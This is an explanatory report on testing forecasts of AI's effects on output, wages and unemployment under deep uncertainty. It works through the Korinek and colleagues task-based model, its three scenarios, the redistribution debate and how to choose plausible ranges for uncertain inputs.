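# Testing forecasts of AI's economic impact under deep uncertainty: sensitivity analysis, scenario discovery and robust decision making

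## Deep uncertainty and why a single forecast of AI's economic effects is not enough

Economists, international organisations and AI companies have published forecasts of what artificial intelligence (AI) will do to output, wages and jobs, and the forecasts differ by a factor of ten or more. The economist Daron Acemoglu is near the bottom of the range. He estimates that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity (TFP), the economy's output per combined unit of labour and capital. The Wharton Budget Model puts the gain in US output at 1.5 percent by 2035. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, expects AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the countries most open to it. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures alongside a warning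 from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent within five years. The top of the range comes from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute. In its most extreme scenario, the US economy is growing by 15.4 percent a year in 2030, against 2 percent without AI.

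Some policymakers, such as the US Federal Reserve, have to act before forecasters agree. The Fed must aim for both high employment and stable prices, and AI affects both. It has a task force to help its interest-rate committee understand how, as Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment* describes. Averaging the forecasts would not help the committee much. Korinek and colleagues' mildest scenario has growth of 2.4 percent in 2030, and the midpoint between that and 15.4 percent is 8.9 percent, which neither a sceptic nor an enthusiast would defend. It would be more useful for the committee to know why the forecasts differ and which decisions would be sensible whichever forecast turns out to be right.

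### What deep uncertainty means

Researchers who study decisions of this kind speak of deep uncertainty. The standard definition comes from Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a book from the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute. Uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

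- the models that describe how the main forces at work produce the outcome;
- the probability distributions of the uncertain quantities in those models, that is, which values they could take and how likely each value is;
- how to value the possible outcomes against one another.

Any one of these is enough to make uncertainty deep, and so is disagreement. If two economists are each quite sure of their own model but disagree, the finance minister who has to listen to both is deeply uncertain. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* still uses the same three parts in its definition and names "experts or stakeholders" as the people who do not know or cannot agree.

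Risk, in the technical sense, is much easier to deal with than deep uncertainty. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, quote the textbook distinction that Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa drew in 1957. Under risk, each action leads to one of several outcomes with known probabilities, as at a roulette table. Under uncertainty, the probabilities are "completely unknown, or not even meaningful". Economists still call this Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risk in 1921. Deep uncertainty is broader because it isn't limited to probabilities. People can also be deeply uncertain about which equations to use, or about whether higher output makes up for lost jobs. In intermediate cases, the evidence supports a range of probabilities (say, between 10 and 40 percent) but no single figure within it.

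Statistical error, by contrast, is the gap between an estimate from a sample and the true value in the whole population, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults, and the median respondent expected people in 2030 to use AI for 40 percent of the work it can do. A sample that large gives a quite precise estimate of the median opinion but very little information about what people will actually do in 2030, and surveying ten times as many adults would not change that.

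### Two unemployment rates

Next month's US unemployment rate is uncertain, but not deeply so. Government statisticians measure it with a household survey whose sampling error they can calculate, the rate seldom moves by more than a few tenths of a point in a month, and forecasters can check how far past forecasts tended to miss. They can therefore put a sensible range around the number without settling on a theory of the labour market. This is close to risk in the technical sense, with some statistical error added. But no range based on earlier months would have included the jump in April 2020, when pandemic closures pushed the rate from 4.4 percent to above 14 in a single month. Lempert and colleagues make the general point that a model fitted to history can be trusted only as long as nothing surprising happens.

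Forecasts of unemployment in 2030 differ even on the assumption that AI can do most office work by then. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports that the median economist expects 5 to 6 percent however fast AI advances. Korinek and colleagues get 11.9 percent in their extreme scenario, in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. Better knowledge of how capable AI will be would not close this gap. Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers and forecasters with a record of accuracy what they expected at several levels of AI progress. Most of the experts' disagreement about long-run economic outcomes came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different beliefs about how soon it would arrive.

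All three parts of the definition apply. Economists do not agree on the equations. Korinek and colleagues, for example, leave out the possibility that people who lose their jobs spend less and so put others out of work, an omission they list among their model's limits. No one can derive the probabilities from past data either. A central quantity in the model is how quickly displaced office workers would find other work, and they say nobody can estimate it precisely because AI has not yet displaced a significant share of workers.

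Another such quantity is how slowly employers cut office workers' pay when demand for these workers falls. Researchers have not agreed on a value for it. If pay adjusts at once, total unemployment in the extreme scenario is 3.1 percent, below the model's normal rate of 3.8 percent. If pay adjusts very slowly, unemployment is 15.2 percent, well above the peak that followed the 2008 financial crisis.

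The low figure comes with lower wages. With fully flexible pay, office wages end up 42 percent below where they would have been without AI, while with very rigid pay they end up 3 percent above. Reasonable people differ on whether it is worse for nearly everyone to have work at much lower pay or for one worker in seven to have none while the rest keep their wages, and no data will settle the question. They may also differ on whether the unemployment rate is the right measure. Morningstar notes that many people who lose work to AI would retire early or give up looking, and the official rate does not count them.

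### Running a model to predict and running it to explore

An economic model is a set of equations that link quantities such as output, wages and employment. An analyst supplies some of the numbers, called inputs, and uses the model to calculate others, called outputs. Calibration means choosing the inputs so that the model fits observed data or published estimates. Korinek and colleagues, for instance, set the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers, at 60 percent, a conventional figure for the United States. For adoption, the share of the affected work that people actually do with AI, they start from 10 percent in mid-2026, drawing on a Census Bureau survey of firms. No survey can measure adoption in 2030 in advance, so they assume 20, 40 or 60 percent, depending on the scenario.

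Economists who accept the same equations can still publish very different forecasts, because differences in inputs of this sort multiply. In Korinek and colleagues' model, the productivity gain from AI depends on the product of three inputs: exposure (the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect), adoption, and the gain per task. Between the mildest and the most extreme scenario, exposure rises from 0.2 to 0.5, adoption from 0.2 to 0.6, and the gain per task from 0.3 to 0.8 on a logarithmic scale. No input more than triples, but the product rises twentyfold, from 0.012 to 0.24. This calculation leaves out much of the model, but the full model gives nearly the same ratio: TFP in 2030 is 0.7 percent higher than without AI in the mildest scenario and 13.4 percent higher in the most extreme.

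Analysts usually use models in a way that Lempert and colleagues call predict-then-act. They predict the consequences of each option, weight them by their likelihood, and recommend the option with the best average result. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that this works well where there are solid grounds for the probabilities, but they object to using it for long-range questions, where the recommendation depends on assumptions that nobody can check. They cite World3, the computer model behind the 1970s study *Limits to Growth*, which tended to produce economic collapse as resources ran short. Economists objected that the model left out prices, which in a real economy rise as resources become scarce and lead people to use less of them. This omission was a large part of why the model produced collapse.

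Exploratory modelling uses the same kind of equations, but the analyst sets a plausible range for every uncertain input and runs the model hundreds, thousands or even millions of times, with a different combination of values each time. One complete set of input values is a future, and all the combinations that the analyst treats as plausible make up the parameter space. No single run counts as the forecast. Together, the runs produce a large table of assumptions and their consequences, which the analyst can search for patterns. Such a table can show what would have to be true for wages to fall, even if nobody knows whether those things are true.

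However many times an analyst runs a model, its equations still limit the results. A model with no link between lost wages and spending, for example, will never show a slump in demand. A close fit to past data does not guarantee a wide enough range of outcomes either. In *Identifying scenarios of interest under deep uncertainty*, Kwakkel, Auping and van den End (2026) ran several versions of a model of the euro area through many combinations of financial shocks. The larger versions matched the historical data better, but they tended to produce a narrower range of outcomes and so under-represent the extremes.

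Three methods make a table of model runs useful to readers. With variance-based sensitivity analysis, analysts measure how much of the spread in a result comes from each input, alone and in combination with others, and so identify the assumptions behind the disagreement. They use scenario discovery to find the conditions under which a particular result appears, such as the combinations of adoption and automation that go with falling wages. In robust decision making, they test each policy in every future to find one that does reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of futures.

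### From combat simulations to central banks

These ideas grew out of an argument at RAND in the 1980s over computer simulations of war. When a British fleet set out for the Falkland Islands in 1982, sceptics challenged the modellers to predict how the fighting would go. The modellers declined, saying that their simulations were meant to give insight. The sceptics questioned the value of insight from a model whose predictions nobody trusted. In 1993 Steven Bankes, who co-wrote the 2003 book, answered that a model that cannot predict may still be useful for working out what different assumptions imply, provided that the analyst runs it under many of them.

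Climate policy was an early application. Mogensen and Thorstad describe a study from 2000 in which David Robalino and Robert Lempert compared carbon taxes, subsidies for clean technology and a mixture of both. The study used 1,611 combinations of input values to represent a far larger set of possible combinations. The 2003 book extended the approach to economic growth and the environment over the whole twenty-first century. By 2015 the field had its own professional society. Water planning became another main use because reservoirs and flood defences last for decades, during which rainfall and populations change. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* (Kwakkel, Walker and Haasnoot, 2016) applies the RAND definition to planners who face this problem.

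Macroeconomists were late to adopt exploratory modelling. Kwakkel, Auping and van den End, in a paper published by the Dutch central bank, date its first use in macroeconomics to 2025. By then, central banks had begun making more use of scenarios for their own reasons. In 2024 Ben Bernanke, former chair of the Federal Reserve, advised putting less weight on a central forecast and more on alternative scenarios, and the European Central Bank has also expanded its scenario work.

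Most work on AI's economic effects still compares a handful of cases. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, examine federal debt and possible policy responses under several long-term scenarios because they consider the size and timing of the effects highly uncertain. Korinek and colleagues go somewhat further. Besides their three scenarios, they ran the model once for each of 3,259 survey respondents, using that person's answers. In the middle half of those runs, output in 2030 was between 3 and 19 percent above its path without AI. This resembles an exploratory exercise, except that the futures come from the beliefs of members of the public, and several disputed inputs, including how slowly pay adjusts, stay fixed.

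### Can a decision maker do without probabilities?

A serious objection is that decision makers have to hold some probabilities anyway. A government that declines to prepare for mass unemployment is betting that it is unlikely, even if it never states a number. On this view, it is better to state the number so that others can criticise it. The philosopher John Broome, whom Mogensen and Thorstad quote, takes this position on climate change. He grants that the evidence does not settle the probabilities, but still advises policymakers to "do your best with probabilities and values" and choose the option with the highest expected value (each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, then added up). Experts can supply such probabilities for AI, as in Karger and colleagues' survey, where economists on average gave a 61.4 percent probability to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030.

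Lempert and colleagues reply that the likelihoods of such events cannot be known, and that experts consistently underestimate how often they will be surprised. They add that everyone in a policy dispute understands which assumptions favour which policy, so each side will pick the probabilities that support what it already wants. Mogensen and Thorstad see another worry behind the argument for robustness, which is that the policy that looks best under someone's best guess may be disastrous under other probabilities that the evidence allows just as well. Conclusions should therefore not rest on probabilities that nobody can defend.

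The strength of this reply depends on what the analyst does next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a retraining programme costs $1 billion in every future and saves $5 billion in futures where AI displaces workers on a large scale. Its expected savings exceed its cost if the probability of those futures is above 20 percent. Someone who thinks the probability is 30 percent and someone who thinks it is 80 percent can both support the programme without agreeing on the figure. Someone who thinks it is 5 percent will oppose the programme, but the three need only debate whether the probability is above or below 20 percent. The analyst still uses probabilities, but only at the end and only as precisely as the decision requires.

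The reply is weaker when an analyst reports that a policy "works in 80 percent of futures". Mogensen and Thorstad worry that such a measure of robustness is really a probability, since a plain count gives every future the same weight, although they think the worry may be answerable. The count also depends on the ranges the analyst chose. If the analyst extends the pessimistic end of one input's range, the 80 percent may fall to 60, even though nothing new has been learned about the world. The share of futures in which a policy works is therefore not its chance of success, and a conclusion that rests on that share needs checking against other ranges and weights. Robalino and Lempert ran a similar check in their climate study. They varied the probability of severe climate damage and the probability that the economy departs from textbook assumptions about learning and economies of scale, and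 mapped which policy performed better. The mixture of taxes and subsidies was the better choice wherever both probabilities were moderate or large.

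## How models turn assumptions about AI into output, wages and jobs

Sensitivity analysis, scenario discovery and robust decision making all need a model to work on. The model that Korinek and colleagues published in September 2026 suits all three because it has few inputs, the paper gives a source or reason for each, and readers can approximate the main results with a calculator. The model follows the US economy month by month from 2024 to the start of 2030 and compares it with the same economy without AI.

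### An economy made of tasks

The model treats every job as a bundle of tasks. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a web page that accompanies the paper, gives the example of a nurse who draws blood, charts patients' vital signs, orders supplies and prepares discharge instructions. AI cannot bathe a patient, but it could help the nurse draft the instructions, and it might take over the charting and ordering entirely. New tasks may also appear, such as checking how well an AI system ranks incoming patients by urgency.

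People perform each task millions of times, and AI spreads through these repetitions one by one, so at any moment firms use AI to review some contracts but not others. For each piece of work, a firm uses either a worker or capital, whichever is cheaper. Capital includes software and computing power as well as machines. AI can make a worker more productive (augmentation) or do the task outright (automation). Automation moves the work from labour to capital, but the cost of the work falls by the same amount in both cases.

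In the model, AI affects only cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62.4 percent of US workers. Tasks in other occupations, such as construction, cleaning and transport, stay the same because the model leaves out advances in robotics. The division is crude. It counts registered nurses and other healthcare practitioners as cognitive workers, yet Anthropic also mentions nursing as a job that displaced programmers might move into.

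### From cheaper tasks to higher productivity

Korinek and colleagues use a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978 to calculate how much the whole economy gains when some tasks become cheaper. For small changes, the rise in TFP equals the fall in each task's cost multiplied by that task's share of total spending, added up over all tasks. A 10 percent saving on a task that accounts for 1 percent of spending therefore raises TFP by about 0.1 percent.

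Firms will also reorganise their work around the cheaper tasks. The theorem leaves this out because, if firms were already producing at the lowest possible cost, small rearrangements add almost nothing to the direct saving. The theorem therefore assumes an efficient economy with competitive prices.

Take $100 of spending before AI. The labour share is 60 percent, so $60 pays for work done by people. In the paper's substantial scenario, AI can affect 30 percent of that work, measured by what employers pay for it, which is $18. Adoption is 40 percent, so people use AI for $7.20 of it. The gain per task is 0.45, which saves about $3.24. In general:

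TFP gain ≈ labour share × exposure × adoption × gain per task

With these numbers, 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3 percent.

The 0.45 is on a logarithmic scale, so it means that the cost of a piece of work falls to 64 percent of its old level or, equivalently, that the same resources produce 57 percent more. The exact solution of the model's equations is 0.029, slightly lower than the formula's result, because the formula keeps spending shares fixed. In the model, people spend a smaller share of their money on work that AI has made cheap, so each further saving on that work has a smaller effect. The gap widens as AI improves. With the extreme scenario's inputs, the formula gives 0.144 and the exact solution is about 0.122 (a calculation that is not in the paper and leaves out AI's effect on research).

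The speed at which spending shifts depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how readily buyers replace one task with another when relative prices change. At the chosen value of 0.5, buyers don't substitute readily. For example, a law firm whose contract reviews become almost free still has to meet its clients, and the meetings make up a growing share of the bill. The essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* calls such bottlenecks "weak links". It notes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive.

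AI also speeds up research slightly in the model, because research spending is a share of GDP and a richer economy therefore finds new ideas faster. If GDP is 5 percent higher, TFP growth rises from 1.00 to at most 1.05 percent a year. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger by 2030. The model has no feedback loop in which AI research produces better AI, so anyone who expects one has to add its effect by hand, for instance as a higher gain per task. According to Anthropic, more than one economist who read a draft thought the model might underestimate how much AI could accelerate technological progress.

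### How workers and owners of capital divide the gain

Two of the model's inputs, the automation share and the new-task ratio, affect who receives the productivity gain but do not appear in the formula for productivity.

With competitive markets, everything the economy produces goes either to workers as wages or to the owners of capital as rent. The wage and the rental price of capital must therefore absorb the whole productivity gain between them:

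labour share × rise in the wage + capital share × rise in the rental price ≈ TFP gain

If the rental price of machines doesn't change, workers receive the whole gain. Dividing 0.032 by 0.6 shows that the wage in the substantial scenario would be about 5.5 percent higher than without AI. Standard models predict this outcome in the long run, because firms can always build more machines, and the return on them eventually goes back to normal.

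Four years is too short to count as the long run, so Korinek and colleagues set the capital supply elasticity at 3, meaning the capital stock grows by 3 percent for each 1 percent rise in the rental price. In the substantial scenario, the rental price rises by 4.6 percent, or 0.045 in logs. Owners of capital receive 0.4 × 0.045 = 0.018, more than half of the gain, and the wage rises by 1.9 percent instead of 5.5 percent.

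Automation causes most of that rise in the rental price. When AI takes over a task, all the pay for that task becomes spending on capital, even if the saving is tiny. In the paper's approximate equation, the scenario's productivity gain adds 0.054 to the demand for capital and automation adds 0.118. Dividing the sum by 3.83 (the supply elasticity plus an allowance for firms using less capital as its price rises) gives a rental price increase of 0.045. The average wage could fall if AI automated a great deal of work but saved little on it, and the supply of capital responded slowly.

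The same method gives the labour share. AI does 12 percent of the work (0.30 × 0.40) and automates three quarters of that. The new-task ratio is 0.25, so cognitive workers gain one new task for every four that AI automates. The net loss is 0.12 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.0675, which on its own would cut the labour share by nearly 7 percent of its level. Spending shifts towards the work people still do, which raises the share by about 2 percent, while more expensive capital lowers it by 1.5 percent. Together these changes reduce the labour share from 60 percent of income to about 56.4, close to the full model's 56.1.

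GDP rises by much more than TFP because the economy also accumulates capital. In the substantial scenario, the capital stock is 13.8 percent larger than it would be without AI, which adds roughly 5 percent to output on top of the 3 percent from TFP.

### How displaced workers become unemployed

In this model, a richer economy needs more electricians and cleaners, and AI does not make them more productive. The labour force is fixed in size, so the extra workers have to come from cognitive occupations, and switching occupations takes time.

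Each month, employers in cognitive occupations work out how many people they want at current pay. If they have too many, they stop replacing those who quit and then lay off any remaining surplus. Employers in other occupations advertise some of the extra jobs they need to fill. Unemployed people search in both groups of occupations, and those who don't find work are still unemployed when the next month begins.

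Three inputs govern how many people are out of work at any moment:

- **Wage rigidity.** Cognitive pay moves only gradually towards the level at which everyone attached to these occupations would have a job. At the chosen value of 0.5, half of any gap remains after a year.
- **Ease of changing occupation.** A value of 0.17 means that an hour spent looking for work outside one's own group counts for as much as ten minutes inside it. In the extreme scenario the value is 0.04, or less than two and a half minutes.
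- **Hiring speed.** Employers in the growing occupations advertise between a tenth and a half of their missing jobs each month, depending on the scenario.

In a case from Anthropic that matches the substantial scenario, cognitive occupations have lost jobs equal to 2.5 percent of all workers by 2030. By then, 1.8 percent of all workers have moved into other occupations, and 0.7 percent still need to move.

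### The modest, substantial and extreme scenarios

A scenario in this paper is a named set of inputs. Korinek and colleagues chose three scenarios, which share the values in the last five rows of this table and differ in the other rows.

| Input | Modest | Substantial | Extreme | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure in 2030 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | Assumed, within published ratings of what AI could do |
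| Adoption in 2030 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | Assumed |
| Gain per task in 2030 (log) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 | Assumed; starting values draw on trials |
| Automation share | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | Assumed; 0.50 resembles current chatbot use |
| New-task ratio | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | Assumed; 0.50 resembles 1987–2017 |
| Ease of changing occupation | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.17 estimated from data; the others assumed |
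| Hiring speed, per month | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | Assumed |
| Capital supply elasticity | 3 | 3 | 3 | Half of a published long-run value |
| Substitution between tasks | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | One of several conflicting estimates |
| Wage rigidity, per year | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Judgement; evidence conflicts |
| Labour share before AI | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Conventional US figure |
| Cognitive share of employment | 0.624 | 0.624 | 0.624 | Measured |

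The model then gives these results for the start of 2030.

| Result in 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, % above the path without AI | 0 | 1.6 | 8.3 | 32.4 |
| GDP growth, % a year | 2.0 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
| TFP, % above the path without AI | 0 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 13.4 |
| Labour share, % of income | 60.0 | 59.4 | 56.1 | 45.2 |
| Average wage, % above the path without AI | 0 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 9.7 |
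| Wage in cognitive occupations, % | 0 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −11.5 |
| Wage in all other occupations, % | 0 | 1.1 | 5.9 | 33.6 |
| Cognitive employment, % change since mid-2026 | – | −0.5 | −3.9 | −21.5 |
| Unemployment, all workers, % | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers, % | 2.9 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 17.9 |

The average wage rises in all three scenarios, but in the extreme one cognitive workers earn slightly less in 2030 than they did in mid-2026. Construction workers and cleaners in that scenario earn a third more than they would have without AI, because their labour has become scarce.

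The three scenarios start from the same levels of AI exposure and adoption in mid-2026, which then rise along S-shaped curves of different steepness. Almost all the divergence comes after 2027, so weak effects in today's statistics are compatible with any of the three. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, Anton Korinek says it will become clear over the next year or two how fast capabilities, adoption and productivity gains are moving.

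Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, so the middle one is not a central forecast. The economists who read the draft disagreed about which scenarios to take seriously. Anthropic reports that some regarded the extreme one as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. One of those readers, Ben Moll, has since written an essay with Alex Imas that dismisses predictions of double-digit growth within a decade. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* that Moll thinks such growth would need several things to happen together. Automation would have to spread far faster than it ever has, AI would have to start improving itself, and people would have to keep spending on whatever AI makes cheap.

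### Which inputs rest on measurement

The well-measured inputs mostly describe the labour market before AI. The Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, provides the size of the two groups of occupations, the normal unemployment rate and how often people find work. It is also the source of the 0.17 figure for changing occupation. Among unemployed people who found a job in the 2010s, 19 percent of those from cognitive occupations moved to the other group, and 11 percent of those from the other group moved to cognitive occupations. Even this estimate depends on which workers are included. It would be about 0.09 if it were fitted only to managers and professionals, who switch less often than sales and office staff.

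The conventional labour share of 60 percent is uncertain. Axios puts the workers' share at a record low of 53 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Published measures differ in what they count, so this does not show that 60 percent is wrong. But the productivity gain in the formula is proportional to the labour share, so using 53 percent would lower the gain in the worked example from 3.2 percent to 2.9 percent.

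Estimates of current AI use involve a good deal of judgement. The starting value for exposure, 0.14, is based on the tasks for which people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, at work. Korinek and colleagues count assistive use at half weight and treat Claude as a stand-in for all AI systems. For adoption, the Census Bureau found that 18 percent of firms used AI in late 2025. The paper's starting value is 10 percent, a figure that no survey gives directly. It is lower than the Census figure because firms that use AI do so for few of their tasks, and only some of the time.

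The starting values for the gain per task, 0.30 to 0.45, reflect field trials and the experience of leading firms. A separate estimate based on conversations with Claude was 1.6, about four times as large. The automation share also starts from data. About half of the use of Claude's chat service looks like automation, as does about three quarters of its use through the developer interface. The extreme scenario uses a share of 0.90 to describe a world in which AI agents do most of the work on their own.

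Two of the shared inputs are compromises. The capital supply elasticity of 3 is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply, but half the long-run value in the study the paper draws on. The reason given for exceeding the historical rate is that AI runs largely on computing equipment, which investors around the world finance and which can be built in a year or two. For wage rigidity, studies of people who keep their jobs suggest a value near 0.9, while the pay of new hires adjusts almost at once. The paper uses an intermediate value of 0.5, on the argument that employers cut pay more readily after a large and visible shock.

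Almost everything about AI in 2030 is therefore an assumption, and so is much of what determines how the economy responds to it.

### How much redistribution would the extreme scenario need?

In the extreme scenario, total labour income is almost the same as it would have been without AI. Workers receive 45 percent of GDP instead of 60 percent, but GDP is 1.32 times as large, and 0.45 × 1.32 is about 0.59. Owners of capital receive the entire increase in GDP, and their income is 81 percent higher.

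Workers in other occupations gain about as much as cognitive workers lose. Total wages in cognitive occupations are 31 percent below their path without AI, counting the unemployed as earning nothing. Korinek and colleagues calculate that making up this loss would take transfers of about 9 percent of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare together, and would still leave the rest of the economy more than 20 percent better off. But they point out that no government has made transfers of that scale in response to technological change. American factory workers displaced by Chinese imports were mostly not compensated.

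The economist Alex Tabarrok thinks this is too gloomy. He starts from the same multiplication in *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution. If AI raises growth from 2 to 5 percent a year for a decade, the labour share can fall from 60 to about 45 percent before workers as a whole lose anything. With growth of 10 percent, it can fall to 28 percent. Even if it then fell further, to 22.9 percent, a transfer of 5.3 percent of GDP would make up the loss.

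In his reply to the paper, Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, ran its code forward to a ten-year horizon. Only the modest scenario then required any net transfer to labour as a whole. He gives three reasons why the 9 percent for cognitive workers also overstates the difficulty:

- Occupations can shrink through retirement and entry. A retiring accountant does not have to retrain as a nurse if a young person chooses nursing over accounting.
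- Governments can compensate workers by taxing consumption instead of labour. With a labour share of 45 percent, each dollar shifted in this way relieves workers of 55 cents on balance, so a shift worth 5 percent of GDP would give them 2.75 percent.
- Governments have found large sums before. US unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020, and Britain paid slaveowners roughly 5 percent of GDP after abolition.

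These points reduce the problem less than they seem to. Tabarrok concedes that retirement and entry will have little effect by 2030, the date of the 9 percent estimate. His ten-year run also extends the model beyond the period its designers intended. They stopped at 2030 largely because they had left out robots, which could undercut workers in the occupations that gain in the extreme scenario.

The tax shift would help all workers, including those whose pay has already risen by a third. Cognitive workers earn about 43 percent of all wages in the extreme scenario, so if relief were proportional to earnings, they would receive only about 1.2 percent of GDP (a rough calculation from the paper's results). The precedents are smaller than 9 percent of GDP, and Britain paid only once, whereas displaced workers would need support every year. Tabarrok's argument that the money would exist is stronger.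 The economy's gain in this scenario is almost three times the cognitive workers' loss, as Korinek and colleagues also say.

That conclusion depends on rapid growth arriving together with mass displacement. Marginal Revolution acknowledges that redistribution becomes very difficult if the labour share collapses while growth stays ordinary. The paper's range of inputs allows this combination. In a footnote, Korinek and colleagues combine the AI from the "substantial" scenario with extreme automation, no new tasks, slow re-employment and scarce capital. GDP rises by 7.2 percent, and compensating cognitive workers takes 84 percent of the gain.

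### Why three scenarios cannot show which input matters

The footnote's combination lies outside the three scenarios because their inputs change together. Seven inputs differ between scenarios. With three settings each, they could form 2,187 combinations, of which the scenarios cover three. A reader therefore cannot tell whether wider adoption, more automation or the difficulty of changing occupation causes unemployment to rise from 4.6 to 11.9 percent. Faster hiring outside cognitive work, also one of the seven, partly offsets the others in the extreme scenario, but the published figures do not show how much it reduces unemployment.

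Scenarios do not have to be ordered by severity. Dynan and colleagues, for example, examine different combinations of faster productivity growth, greater inequality, job displacement and a higher capital share. But a handful of scenarios provides too few comparisons to separate the effects of many inputs.

An illustrative calculation, which is not in the paper but uses its equations for an economy with full employment, shows how much this can hide. With all inputs at their modest values, the labour share in 2030 is 59.4 percent. Raising exposure, adoption and the gain per task to their extreme values lowers it to about 57 percent. Setting only automation and new tasks to their extreme values lowers it to about 58 percent. Making both changes together lowers it to about 45 percent, a fall more than three times the sum of the two separate falls.

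## Choosing plausible ranges for the uncertain inputs

To find out what each of the seven inputs does, an analyst has to first choose a range for each and then vary them separately. The range for adoption in 2030 could be 0.2 to 0.6, as in Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, or 0.1 to 0.9, and the model will run with either.

### What makes a range plausible

The plausible range for an input includes every value that the evidence does not rule out and that some informed person would defend. An analyst can set this range without judging some values in it more likely than others.

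A confidence interval covers only statistical error. A trial of an AI assistant in a call centre may estimate the time saved there, with that tool, to within a few percentage points. But the trial's interval doesn't apply to the average gain per task in 2030, which covers all the cognitive work that people will then do with AI, much of it with tools nobody has built yet. In *Position*, a paper on forecasting AI's effects on work, Lee (2026) calls such experiments credible locally but of limited help in judging how AI will spread.

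A worst case is a single future, and which future it is depends on the outcome being measured. In Korinek and colleagues' model, a higher automation share raises GDP, because it draws in more capital, but lowers labour's share of income. The worst case for GDP is therefore a low automation share, while the worst case for labour's share is a high one. There is also no obvious limit to how extreme a worst case should be, and the most extreme version would have AI doing all cognitive work by 2030.

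The choice of ranges matters more than any later step. No number of model runs will cover a future outside the ranges, and the ranges also affect which inputs seem to matter most.

### Making the definitions match

In 2024 Acemoglu and, separately, the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the same formula. Acemoglu estimated a ten-year TFP gain of 0.66 percent, while Aghion and Bunel estimated 6.8 percent. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, a web page with a calculator, lists both sets of inputs next to those of Korinek and colleagues. Four definitions differ between the columns, so not all the inputs are directly comparable.

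- **Gain per task.** Acemoglu assumes a cost saving of 27 percent, and Aghion and Bunel 40 percent. Korinek and colleagues use logarithms, so their 0.80 is a saving of 55 percent and not 80. Converting the other way, 40 percent becomes 0.51, and with 0.51 in the formula Aghion and Bunel's total rises from 6.8 to 8.7 percent.
- **Exposure.** The 2024 papers measure exposed tasks as a share of GDP (20 and 60 percent) and multiply by a labour share adjusted for exposure (53.5 and 57 percent). Korinek and colleagues measure them as a share of all wages and multiply by the ordinary 60 percent. The products are comparable. Pay for exposed work is 11 percent of GDP for Acemoglu, 34 percent for Aghion and Bunel, and 12 to 30 percent in the three scenarios.
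- **Adoption.** The 2024 papers use the share of exposed tasks that would be profitable to automate, 23 or 50 percent. A task can be profitable to automate for years before most firms do it, so putting these figures in the place of adoption assumes that firms take every such opportunity within the decade.
- **Period.** The 2024 papers cover ten years and the scenarios six. Aghion and Bunel's total is more than twice the 3.1 percent of the substantial scenario, but the yearly rates are fairly close, at 0.68 and 0.51 percentage points.

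### Three sets of ranges for one formula

Range set A comes from the two 2024 papers, and set B spans the modest to the extreme scenario. Set C covers the middle half of answers to the August 2026 survey of US adults. The last three rows show the results of putting all the low values, then all the high values, into the productivity formula. The calculation for set C is illustrative and uses the labour share from set B.

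| | A: Acemoglu; Aghion and Bunel | B: modest to extreme scenario | C: middle half of US adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.20; 0.60 | 0.20 to 0.50 | 0.20 to 0.59 |
| Adoption | 0.23; 0.50 | 0.20 to 0.60 | 0.22 to 0.61 |
| Gain per task | 27%; 40% saving (0.31; 0.51 in logs) | 0.30 to 0.80 | 0.09 to 1.02 |
| Labour share | 0.535; 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Period | Ten years | 2024 to 2030 | 2024 to 2030 |
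| TFP gain, all inputs low | 0.66% | 0.72% | 0.24% |
| TFP gain, all inputs high | 6.8% | 14.4% | 22% |
| High result ÷ low result | 10 | 20 | 93 |

The formula overstates large gains, and the model's exact equation gives about 18 percent for the top of set C. Even so, a 10 percent TFP gain is impossible under set A but possible under the other two.

Set A is two points rather than a range, since neither paper offered its numbers as limits. Aghion and Bunel's estimates alone run from 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, depending on their assumptions about adoption and profitability. Both papers also predate two years of progress in AI. Set B was meant as a range, but the same five people chose both ends.

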